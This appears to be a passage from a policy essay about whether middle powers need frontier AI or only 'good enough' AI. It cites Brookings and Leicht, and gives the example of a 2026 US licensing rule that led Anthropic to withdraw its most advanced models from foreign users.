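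Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers need enough capacity but cannot match the United States or China in everything. None of these proposals sets a level for the United States or China, and a level based on schools and courts would not ease either government's fear that the other will use AI to dominate it.

Smaller countries may not be content with good enough AI either. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks there is a decent chance that a middle power will need the very best AI for at least some uses, partly because falling behind other countries is itself a disadvantage. If so, countries would again judge what is enough by comparing themselves with others, as they did when the nuclear standards failed.

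Buying the best AI from abroad has a different weakness, which is that a foreign government can cut off access. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere, and allied governments and businesses lost them without warning. A model that Brazil had trained and hosted on its own machines would have kept working.
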